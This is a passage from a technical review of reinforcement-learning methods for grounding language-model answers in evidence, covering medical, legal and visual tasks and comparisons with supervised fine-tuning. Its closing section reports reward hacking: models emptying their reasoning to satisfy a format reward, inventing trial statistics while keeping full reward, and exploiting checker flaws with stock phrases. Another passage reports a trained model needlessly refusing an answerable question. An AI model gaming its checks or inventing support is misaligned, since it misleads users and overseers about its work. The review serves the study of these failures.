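| Gemma 3 4B | Diagnosis F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| | Grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Diagnosis F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| | Grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

With the full reward, the small Llama model had a higher F1 than an untrained Llama with 70 billion parameters, which scored 51.3. Rewarding correctness alone gave better diagnoses than the full reward in all three cases, by 3 to 5 points. Tamo and colleagues' claim that the method improves grounding without sacrificing accuracy therefore holds only in comparison with the untrained models.

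Rewarding correctness alone also improved grounding somewhat, whereas in the FaithRL experiments it barely changed the share of supported steps. One reason for the difference may be that a model is unlikely to have memorised an individual patient's diagnosis, so it has to read the record to get the answer right.

The gains were smaller when measured with a second entailment checker that was not used in training. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 points across five models, compared with 5 to 30 points when measured with the training checker.

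Many wrong diagnoses also had supported reasoning. For the small Llama model, such cases fell from about 34% of all diagnoses to 24%. Other errors fell faster, so the share of wrong diagnoses that had supported reasoning grew from about 60% to 81%. Checking the reasoning against the record would therefore help a doctor catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

The checker's scores are sometimes doubtful. One patient had chest pain, a 90% blockage in a coronary artery and a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The trained Llama model's first diagnosis was myocardial ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and its reasoning scored 0.93. A model with supervised fine-tuning cited the same troponin level and diagnosed a type of heart attack, which is closer to the first reference answer, acute myocardial infarction, but its reasoning scored −0.35.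 Both diagnoses rest on evidence in the record, so it is hard to see why the scores differ so much.

### Answering bar exam questions

For law, Tamo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, each with a passage of law that supports the correct answer. The program checks the chosen letter by exact match, and an entailment checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passage. The paper puts the size of the test set at 173, but its percentages fit 117 questions, which gives these counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

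| Reasoning | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 48 | 8 | 26 |
| Weakly supported | 30 | 18 | 30 | 13 |
| Contradicted | 15 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 71 | 50 | 46 |

Tamo and colleagues emphasise that the share of Llama's correct answers that had supported reasoning rose from 33% to 68%. Three other models improved by 13 to 25 points. However, Llama gained only four correct answers, well within the margin of error, while its wrong answers with supported reasoning rose from 8 to 26. As a result, the share of its answers with supported reasoning that were correct fell from 73% to 65%. The numbers are too small to show that supported reasoning became a less reliable sign of a correct answer, but there is no evidence that it became a more reliable one.

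This may be because the checker compares the reasoning with the law and not with the facts of the case. A response can state a legal rule exactly as the passage does and then apply it wrongly.

### Citing Thai statutes

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, rewarded the citations directly. Their models receive a question with up to ten sections of Thai financial law, only some of them relevant, and write their reasoning, an answer and a list of citations. A response with the wrong layout, or with a citation to a section that wasn't supplied, gets 0. Otherwise the reward is

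R = 1 + 0.5 + F1 of the citations + score for the answer

where the 1 is for the layout and the 0.5 is for citing a supplied section. The researchers tried two ways of scoring the answer. One measures how similar its meaning is to the reference answer, using the same kind of comparison as EvidenceRL. The other asks a 72-billion-parameter model whether the answer covers the reference answer and whether it contradicts it.

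They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, two of which (Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT) already had extra training on Thai text. They tested them on similar questions about financial law and on harder questions from official tax rulings. These are the F1 scores for citations, out of 100:

| Model | Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, similarity | GRPO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Financial law | 41.0 | 56.9 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
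| | Tax rulings | 21.1 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Typhoon2 | Financial law | 36.0 | 57.4 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| | Tax rulings | 12.7 | 10.7 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenThaiGPT | Financial law | 43.0 | 56.1 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| | Tax rulings | 18.5 | 10.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 |

GRPO greatly improved citations on familiar questions. On the tax rulings, it helped the two models with extra Thai training but made the ordinary Qwen model worse, so the gains carried over only partly, even to a neighbouring area of the same country's law. No model could score above 48.1 on the rulings because the search system missed many relevant sections.

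Rewarding the answer also improved the citations. When trained without that reward, OpenThaiGPT had a citation score of 67.0 on financial law, lower than with either method of scoring answers, and its answers were slightly worse than before training.

Measuring similarity took 104 hours of GPU time, compared with 264 for the judge, but it can miss a legal distinction. One question was whether a state agency must pay stamp duty on a research funding agreement. It must, because the agreement is a taxable "contract for work" and the agency's commercial activities disqualify it from the exemption for government bodies. OpenThaiGPT got this right when trained with the judge, but when trained with the similarity score it didn't classify the agreement and answered that the agency was exempt. "Exempt under Section 121" and "not exempt under Section 121" have nearly the same words, so a similarity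 score may barely distinguish them.

### Checking reasoning against an image

Some rewards for visual reasoning don't use the image. *AutoRubric* (2025) uses a text-only judge to check a response against a list of expected reasoning steps. In *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model that correctly answers a question about a video earns extra reward for citing the numbers of key frames. A program checks only that the numbers are valid, so citing nine valid frames earns 0.9 whatever they show. Goyal's reward for references that exist has the same weakness.

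A program can check more if people have already drawn boxes around the relevant objects. The model writes the coordinates of each region it refers to, and the program compares them with the human-drawn boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3. The model can still describe a correctly boxed region wrongly, so researchers also use judge models that can see the image.

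*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, combined both checks. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to imitate a larger model's reasoning about where objects are, then used GRPO with a reward for format and correct answers. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning didn't lead to their answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the model reasoned towards "lamp" and then gave the correct answer, "box". More than a quarter of the visual claims in the trained model's reasoning were wrong. The original Qwen model scored 64.2% without any written reasoning, only 0.9 points below the trained model.

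### Constraints in place of added rewards

Kancheti and colleagues then set minimum levels for three properties. The reasoning should lead to the answer in 95% of responses, 95% of visual claims should be accurate, and box overlap should average 0.7. Each property k has its own advantage and a weight λ_k:

A = A_task + λ_1A_1 + λ_2A_2 + λ_3A_3

After each batch, the program adjusts every weight, keeping it between 0 and 5:

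λ_k ← λ_k + 0.05 × (target − batch average)

The weight on consistency rises by 0.01 if only 75% of responses are consistent and falls by 0.0025 if all of them are. The program scores consistency and visual claims only when the final answer is correct, because the model could otherwise meet the targets with accurate descriptions that lead to wrong answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning doesn't lead to the answer |
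|---|---|---|
| Format and correct answers only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, weights fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate advantages, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The full method also raised the share of accurate visual claims from 72.7% to 86.0%, as measured with GPT-5.4, which was not used as the judge during training. On MindCube, the test with the most inconsistent reasoning, the share rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, so about two in five claims were still inaccurate.

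The constraints seem to matter less than computing a separate advantage for each property. With fixed weights, and therefore no enforced minimum, the model was already almost always consistent. Adjusting the weights added 0.9 points of accuracy, which could be chance because two of the seven tests have 300 questions or fewer. The minimum levels are only targets, and the 86.0% for visual claims is below the 95% target, although that target applied to a different judge and only to correct answers.

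### Hiding part of the image

A judge that sees the image can tell whether a statement is accurate, but not whether the model got it from the image. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which is unrelated to EvidenceRL despite the name, tests this by intervention. During training, a program replaces the model's internal representation of the relevant region with an average of its surroundings, and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It does the same with other regions of similar size and computes

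m = tanh((drop for the relevant region − average drop for the others) / standard deviation of the others)

The reward is

R = R_correct · ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)) + 0.1m

In one group, two responses correctly said that a vehicle had four wheels. The one that assumed the usual two at the front and two at the back scored 0.11, while the one that counted one at the front, two at the back and a spare scored 0.78.

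This reward can still reinforce a lucky guess. If hiding the relevant region has no more effect than hiding any other region, m is 0 and a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5. Suppose a group has one fully grounded answer, one such guess and two wrong answers with m at 0. The rewards are then 1.1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the guess has an advantage of +0.22.

Across nine tests, the method raised the average scores of four models by 1.3 to 11.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, rising from 62.5 to 73.8, while training it on the same data for correctness alone gave 61.2. The gap between the two trained versions is probably too large to come from grounding alone. The correctness-only model's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, fell from 66.2 to 36.0, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

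The training can also make a model unhelpfully strict. Some test questions came with a blank image, including one that asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose correctly, while the trained one replied that it couldn't tell from the image.

### Does a language-model judge count as verifiable?

For questions with no short reference answer or annotated region to check against, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model wrote questions with five to ten weighted criteria each, and a smaller model scored the answers while reading the source passage. The reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned. GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on new questions from 26.1% to 71.7%.

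This is a borderline case of training for grounding, because the model being trained isn't given the passage and must answer from memory. The training may teach it facts and good habits, such as mentioning a method's limitations, but the results don't show that it would use a document better. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, rose from 25.2%, about the level of guessing, to 33.9%.

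The judge is also a borderline case of a verifiable reward. Its scores are verifiable in the sense that it stays fixed during training and checks answers against stated criteria and a source, rather than predicting which answer people would prefer. But an exact-match rule gives the same result whoever runs it, while two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer respects a study's caveats.

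Using several criteria reduces random errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of

(Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

where w_j is the weight of criterion j. Five equal criteria reduce it by a factor of 5, but one criterion with a weight of 6 and four with a weight of 1 reduce it by only 2.5. Errors that affect every criterion, such as a liking for technical vocabulary, don't average out. The rubrics even list expected keywords, which could encourage that particular error.

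A reasonable way to test a judge is to check whether people who apply the same criteria to the same source agree with it. Zhang and colleagues' judge of search agents passed a small version of this test. Bhattarai and colleagues have not measured agreement with people, and they trained and tested with the same judge in a single run. Their 71.7% result shows that the model learned to write answers that this judge rates well, but it doesn't show how much better a scientist would find those answers.

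## Does this training ground answers better than supervised fine-tuning?

Most of the improvements so far are improvements over an untrained model. A developer could instead collect good answers and train the model to imitate them, which is simpler and often cheaper. In the available comparisons, GRPO usually wins when SFT imitates only short answers, and usually loses when SFT imitates complete GPT-4 answers with citations and refusals. The comparisons are hard to interpret, because the two methods rarely had the same help:

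| Method | Training questions | What SFT imitated | What reinforcement learning had in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOE | The same 10,000 | Reference answers of a few words | Written reasoning and a reward for the long answer |
| LongRLVR | The same set of about 46,000 | Answers from a much larger model, perhaps with passage numbers | A reward based on the needed passages |
| Ground-GRPO | 10,000 for SFT, about 3,000 for GRPO | GPT-4 answers with citations and refusals | An entailment checker |
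| FaithRL | The same dataset | The model's own answers, marked as sure or unsure | A 70-billion-parameter judge |

Reinforcement learning also used more compute. CANOE went through its 10,000 questions twice, and the model wrote seven responses per question each time, or 140,000 in total. The proxy reward required about as many again. SFT processed only 10,000 short answers. No study in the table gave the two methods equal compute.

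### When both methods use the same questions

Si and colleagues ran SFT on the 10,000 questions they had written for CANOE. On the exact-match average over eleven tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 47.7 untrained, 50.9 after SFT and 70.3 after CANOE. The small gain from SFT seems to come from shorter answers. When any response containing the reference answer was counted as correct, SFT lowered the average from 57.4 to 56.4 for Llama and from 60.2 to 58.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

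SFT did teach Llama to follow some false passages. On the looser measure, its score rose by 12 points on ConFiQA and by 20 on CNQ. But it fell by 9 points on FaithEval, and on questions with retrieved passages it dropped from 44.8% to 21.0%. Qwen lost less than 4 points on those questions, so something may have gone wrong in Llama's run. Si and colleagues don't report the SFT learning rate or the number of passes through the data, so it's hard to say whether better tuning would have prevented the drops.

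The format also differed. For the false passage about Super Mario, SFT would have trained the model to write only "South Korea", while CANOE has the model reason before answering, both in training and in the tests. A fairer comparison would have used SFT on worked reasoning, which GPT-4o could have written along with the passages. The proxy reward doesn't explain CANOE's lead over SFT, because ordinary GRPO, which doesn't use that reward, scored 66.6 on the short-answer tests by the looser measure, compared with 52.0 for SFT and 51.9 for the untrained model.

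In the LongRLVR experiments, ordinary GRPO had a much smaller lead. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.70 on RULER-QA after SFT, 67.80 after GRPO with a reward for the answer only, and 80.33 after LongRLVR. These are the averages over all three models and all three tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1 |
| SFT | 54.8 |
| GRPO, answer only | 56.0 |
| LongRLVR | 64.5 |

GRPO alone accounts for about 1 of the nearly 10 points between SFT and LongRLVR, and the evidence reward accounts for the rest. That reward depends on lists of needed passages produced by a 235-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues say that all the methods used the same synthetic data, but not whether the SFT examples included those lists before the answers. If they did, the result is strong evidence for reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the comparison mostly tests the value of the lists, and SFT might have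 done much better with them.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) is clearer about its SFT baseline, which was trained on the same data for three passes. However, the judge that rewarded the GRPO model in training also measured faithfulness in the tests, so only the GRPO model could learn what that judge scores highly. Running the judge took four GPUs, as many as training the model.

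GRPO did beat SFT in every comparison of citations in the experiments on Thai law.

### Imitating GPT-4's answers

SFT did much better when it had a stronger teacher. Sim and colleagues compared Ground-GRPO with SFT on Trust-Align, which contains about 10,000 answers from strong models such as GPT-4. They tested four instruction-tuned models on three datasets, and SFT had the higher Trust-Score in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ELI5, where GRPO scored 54.74 and SFT 42.95.

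The parts of the Trust-Score show what each method taught Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Training | Correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI, lists | GRPO | 13.90 | 67.96 | 49.98 | 43.95 |
| | SFT | 56.61 | 75.00 | 50.85 | 60.82 |
| ELI5, long explanations | GRPO | 26.29 | 64.22 | 73.71 | 54.74 |
| | SFT | 25.84 | 64.31 | 38.68 | 42.95 |

On ELI5, GRPO's advantage over SFT came entirely from better citations. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, the citations were about equally good, and GRPO lost mainly because its answers contained far fewer of the expected items. With this model, then, GRPO grounded its answers in the documents at least as well as SFT did, but its list answers were much less complete.

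GRPO never taught the other three models to refuse questions they couldn't answer from the documents. After training, they attempted nearly every question, although only 295 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions were answerable from the documents. SFT avoided this problem because its training data included refusals for the models to copy.

GRPO also trained on less than a third as many examples as SFT. In a separate test, Sim and colleagues found that increasing the examples in GRPO's second stage from 300 to 3,000 steadily improved the Trust-Score. But correctness on QAMPARI rose from 25.96 to 37.84 with the first 1,000 examples and then levelled off, so more data might not have closed that gap. They didn't run SFT on the reasoning models, where GRPO worked more reliably, because Trust-Align contains no written reasoning.

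### Which should come first?

Developers don't have to choose one method. Sim and colleagues also tried them in sequence, sometimes adding DPO on about 17,000 pairs of good and bad answers. The table gives the average Trust-Scores of the four models:

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| SFT | 67.0 | 57.8 | 42.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 66.3 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
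| GRPO, then SFT | 53.3 | 36.0 | 27.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.6 | 57.4 | 45.1 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 65.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| GRPO, SFT, then DPO | 56.0 | 36.3 | 28.9 |

Adding GRPO after SFT improved the long explanations on ELI5 but made the list answers on QAMPARI worse. Nearly all of the improvement on ELI5 came from better citations, with citation scores rising by about 12 points on average. On QAMPARI, both correctness and citation scores fell. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward led the models to list only one or two safe items even when the documents contained more. They also point out that exact matching penalises small changes in wording.

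On ELI5, adding GRPO after SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score by 8 points but did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's. On ExpertQA, GRPO improved five of six distilled models, and Llama was again the exception. Sim and colleagues speculate that Qwen3 benefits more because its developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

Models trained with GRPO and then SFT scored 14 to 22 points lower than models trained with SFT alone. Sim and colleagues say that a model needs some skill before GRPO can help it, so SFT should come first. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the gap, because a model trained with SFT alone also starts without any training in grounding. Perhaps GRPO had made the models' outputs so uniform that the same SFT run could no longer change them enough.

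Distilling from a good teacher model before GRPO doesn't always help. Qwen3-8B learned to cite and refuse with GRPO alone and scored 60.92 on ExpertQA, compared with 55.81 when SFT came first and 57.40 when SFT and DPO came first. Distillation seems most useful for models that rarely earn a reward on their own.

### Examples of when to refuse

Gui and colleagues compared FaithRL with two SFT methods that teach a model to admit uncertainty. For R-Tuning, the untrained model answers every training question, and a program adds "I am sure" to its correct responses and "I am unsure" to its incorrect ones. The model then learns to imitate these responses. In the tests, an unsure response counts as a refusal. CRaFT draws ten responses per question and uses their accuracy and consistency to select the training examples.

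These are Llama 3.1 8B's results, averaged over the three datasets. The last two columns cover only the questions that the documents could answer.

| Training | Correct overall | Wrong overall | Refused an answerable question | Right when it attempted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 15% | 66% |
| R-Tuning | 62.3% | 12.0% | 51% | 61% |
| CRaFT | 57.1% | 10.4% | 65% | 64% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 7% | 86% |
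| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 12% | 87% |

Both SFT methods gave fewer wrong answers than plain GRPO, but only because they refused so often. When they attempted an answerable question, they were right no more often than the untrained model. If they had refused the harder half of the questions, their accuracy on the rest should have risen, so they apparently learned to refuse more without learning which questions they could answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, R-Tuning gave more wrong answers than GRPO (16.9% compared with 14.4%).

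Gui and colleagues blame the labels, which record what the model could do before training and aren't updated as it improves. GRPO samples new responses throughout training, so a question the model should refuse early on can become one it should answer later. This is a good argument against R-Tuning, but a weaker one against SFT in general. R-Tuning never shows the model a correct answer to a question it got wrong, and it trains the model to repeat its wrong answers with "I am unsure" added. Comparing FaithRL with SFT on examples of correct reasoning and well-chosen refusals, like those in Trust-Align, would have been a harder test.

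### Why the two methods teach different things

One proposed explanation is that GRPO trains the model on its own answers, whereas SFT trains it on text that someone else wrote and that the model may never produce by itself. With SFT, the model can also learn to state an answer without learning how to find it. If the example says only "1987", the model might memorise the year, guess it or read it in the museum's history, and SFT does not favour any of the three.

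Another explanation is that GRPO penalises bad answers. To see the difference, consider rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to imitate those. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the three methods increase these quantities:

SFT: log π(y* | q)

Rejection sampling: (1/G) Σ_i r_i log π(o_i | q)

GRPO: (1/G) Σ_i A_i log π(o_i | q)

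Here y* is the example answer and r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gets a question right in seven attempts out of eight. Rejection sampling reinforces the seven correct answers and ignores the mistake. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and the mistake −2.65, so it pushes the model away from the mistake more strongly than it pushes it towards any one correct answer.

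*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection sampling on the same problems. GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate with every set of training problems, and reached 77.8% with one carefully selected set. Both methods trained the model on its own answers, so this can't fully explain GRPO's success. The number of answers can't fully explain it either, because the gap was about as large when GRPO did not sample more of them. The remaining differences include GRPO's penalties for wrong answers and the fresh samples it draws as the model changes. This is the cleanest comparison available, but it measures accuracy, not grounding.

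GRPO may have a further advantage in training grounded answers, because a bad citation can look almost exactly like a good one. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to reason about tables and cite the cells they used. After SFT, about 99% of their citations were valid, but only about 22% of their reasoning was faithful to the cited evidence. SFT spreads its training signal over every token, most of which are layout and ordinary wording, while a wrong cell number changes only one or two. A reward can depend entirely on whether the cell supports the claim, so *RSAT* added a GRPO stage.

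DPO also trains on bad answers, since each preference pair contains one. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With the largest model, GRPO's score on an entailment-based measure of faithful reasoning was 56.4% higher than DPO's. GRPO was less stable with smaller models, where DPO gave steadier improvements.

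That fits the main argument for starting with SFT, which is that weak models rarely earn a reward. However badly a model performs, it learns something from an example answer, but under GRPO it learns nothing from eight equally bad attempts. DeepSeek found the same in mathematics, where its reinforcement learning recipe worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model but distillation worked very well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that this smaller model reasoned correctly too rarely for the reward to improve it.

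### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

If GRPO can only reinforce what a model already does, it may not be able to teach anything new. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues made this case using pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the untrained model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 93%, and the trained model's is 50%.

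Yue and colleagues found that, across many models, the trained version did better with one attempt, but the untrained version overtook it as the number of attempts, K, grew. They concluded that the correct reasoning was already present in the untrained model, and that training made it more frequent while narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@K counts lucky guesses, since a model given a thousand attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge model accepts the reasoning. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@K, but stayed well behind on the stricter measure even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier tests, where the untrained model soon produced sound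 solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, while the training data covered only mathematics with whole-number answers.

This is good evidence that training improved the reasoning as well as the answers, although it depends on the judge being accurate. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge could still underrate the untrained model's reasoning if that model skips steps that the trained one writes out.

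They also offer a proof. Let p_c be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p_c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning gains whenever α is greater than β, even though the reward checks only the answer.

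The same algebra applies to grounding if "sound" means that the model read the answer in the documents and "unsound" means that it relied on memory. Suppose half the responses come from reading, which is right 90% of the time, and half from memory, which is right 30% of the time. The average advantages are then +0.61 and −0.61. If the passages are false, like CANOE's, answers from memory are never right, and the averages become +0.90 and −0.90. If memory is as reliable as reading, both averages are 0. This difference may largely explain why it helps to train on documents that conflict with the model's memory.

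The proof doesn't settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues, because it explains how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some, and their view allows for that. The effect also fades when nearly every answer is correct, because α and β are then almost equal. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easy training questions perfectly, but a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

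### The dispute in 2026

Research published in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving simple steps that the model can already practise. Suppose a problem has six steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 16,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 53% of the time. Whether to call this a new ability or an improved old one is partly a matter of definition.

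*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training has no good way to take a model beyond the limits it had before training, because the model never earns a reward on the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this. Evidence rewards like LongRLVR's are another way to address the problem.

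*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as open. It attributes the improvement on hard competition problems to a small number of decisions that the untrained model would not make. It also cites a finding that starting Qwen3's response with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Where the cue works, the model must already have had the ability.

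Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. The closest test on grounding is *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), which compares GRPO, SFT and DPO on small models. As its title says, it concludes that the improvements work through mechanisms the models already had. The table gives the share of FaithEval questions on which each model followed the false passage:

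| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 62.2% | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 68.5% | 62.0% | not tested |
| SFT with conflicting documents | 70.5% | 64.7% | 78.4% |
| DPO | 71.6% | 67.3% | 77.9% |

GRPO had practically no effect, while SFT and DPO produced small gains. These results support the idea that training for grounding mostly strengthens existing skills, but they don't show what a successful GRPO run would have added.

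The result is the opposite of CANOE's. CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's FaithEval score by about 23 points, while SFT lowered it. The newer study used smaller models, and each of its results comes from a single training run, but the test format may matter more. The newer study scored a single letter from a very short response, limited to 16 tokens for Llama, whereas CANOE's models could reason about the passage before answering. If GRPO mainly teaches a model to consult the document in its written reasoning, a test that leaves no room for reasoning would miss most of the benefit.

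## Can the score rise without the model relying more on the evidence?

A model can give more correct answers, or score higher on a measure of grounding, without relying more on its sources. It may stop using the retrieved passages in its written reasoning, learn what a checker wrongly accepts, or write well-supported reasoning for an answer it had already chosen. Researchers have found examples of all three.

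### A format reward that emptied the reasoning

The standard version of Search-R1 earns a reward only for an exact match. Jin and colleagues also trained a version with an extra reward for using the required tags, and Zhou and colleagues compared the two on seven question sets:

| Measure | Reward for correct answers | With the format reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| Thoughts that use the retrieved passages | 0.608 | 0.363 |
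| Queries that follow from the thought before | 0.846 | 0.764 |
| Answers that appear in the last thought | 0.808 | 0.150 |

After a search, the second model often skipped discussing the passages. It wrote only what it still needed to find, such as "I need to find out who founded the museum", and searched again. It tended to continue until it ran out of permitted searches and had to answer. Its last thought was then another plan to search, so it couldn't contain the answer. The output still earned the format reward, which checked only that the tags were in the right places.

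The drop in the second row also appears with a different judge, so the original judge didn't cause it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same two models' use of passages on Natural Questions at 0.685 without the format reward and 0.241 with it.

However, these scores don't show that the answers stopped depending on the passages. The retrieved text was still in the model's input when it wrote the answer, and a similar model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine scored only 0.276 on exact match. Many of the answers must therefore have come from the passages. But the model no longer wrote out how it got from the passages to the answer, and a lawyer would need that account to check its work.

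### Correct answers with invented support

A medical search agent had a more dangerous problem, because it kept writing out its evidence but made some of it up. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. Before each answer, the model lists and cites the claims behind it. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or didn't support them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

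One question was about a man with diabetes who had had a heart attack. The model retrieved a guideline and recommended the right drugs. It then added from memory that one of them, empagliflozin, had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model still got the full reward because its recommendation was correct.

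A combined quality score would have hidden the drop in factual support. GPT-5.5 rated the responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but the average of the five rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

In EvidenceRL, by contrast, rewarding the model only for correct diagnoses improved grounding somewhat, perhaps because a model can remember the answers to standard medical questions but not an individual patient's diagnosis.

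Chen and colleagues responded with a gate, which withholds the reward for a correct answer unless an entailment checker accepts every claim. Leaving out two small terms that concern the searches, the reward is

R = r_acc · [g > 0] + 0.5g

where r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 if g is positive and 0 if it isn't. If every claim scores above 0.7 for support from its own citations, g is the average of those scores. Otherwise g is −0.5. A group of four answers could give:

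| Answer | Claims | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All supported, average score 0.9 | 1.45 | +1.58 |
| Wrong | All supported, average score 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.14 |
| Right | One unsupported | −0.25 | −0.86 |
| Wrong | One unsupported | −0.25 | −0.86 |

Training with this reward cut the share of unsupported claims to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. Without the gate, but with the 0.5g term, the share was 12.8%. Much of the reduction therefore came from the gate, presumably because without it a correct answer with an invented claim would still earn 0.75, more than a wrong answer with perfect support.

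### How a checker's mistake becomes a lesson

A reward for support is reliable only if the checker can tell supported answers from unsupported ones. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the museum question, and the cited document supports only two of them. If supported answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, a perfect checker gives the two supported answers an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. If the checker wrongly accepts two of those six, the four accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the four rejected ones −1. GRPO then reinforces the two unsupported answers as strongly as the supported ones.

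The lasting damage depends on whether the model can learn to cause the mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach this conclusion from a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. When errors strike at random, supported answers still earn more on average than unsupported ones, by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

where ρ₊ is the share of unsupported answers that the checker accepts and ρ₋ is the share of supported answers that it rejects. With ρ₊ at 0.3 and ρ₋ at 0.1, J is 0.6. In a large group with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, the average advantages are then +0.61 and −0.61 instead of +1 and −1. The model still learns the right lesson, only more slowly.

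Random checker errors would have to be very common to reverse what the model learns, but a predictable error can do so easily. Suppose half of the answers come from reading the history, and the checker accepts only 60% of them because the model sometimes misreads it. The other half use a stock phrase that the checker wrongly accepts 95% of the time. The average advantages are −0.42 for reading and +0.42 for the phrase, so training teaches the model to use the phrase instead of reading the history.

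Models have learned to exploit errors in how their answers are scored. The survey describes an experiment on arithmetic problems in which a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. The model didn't exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. In another study, the judge was a language model that tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

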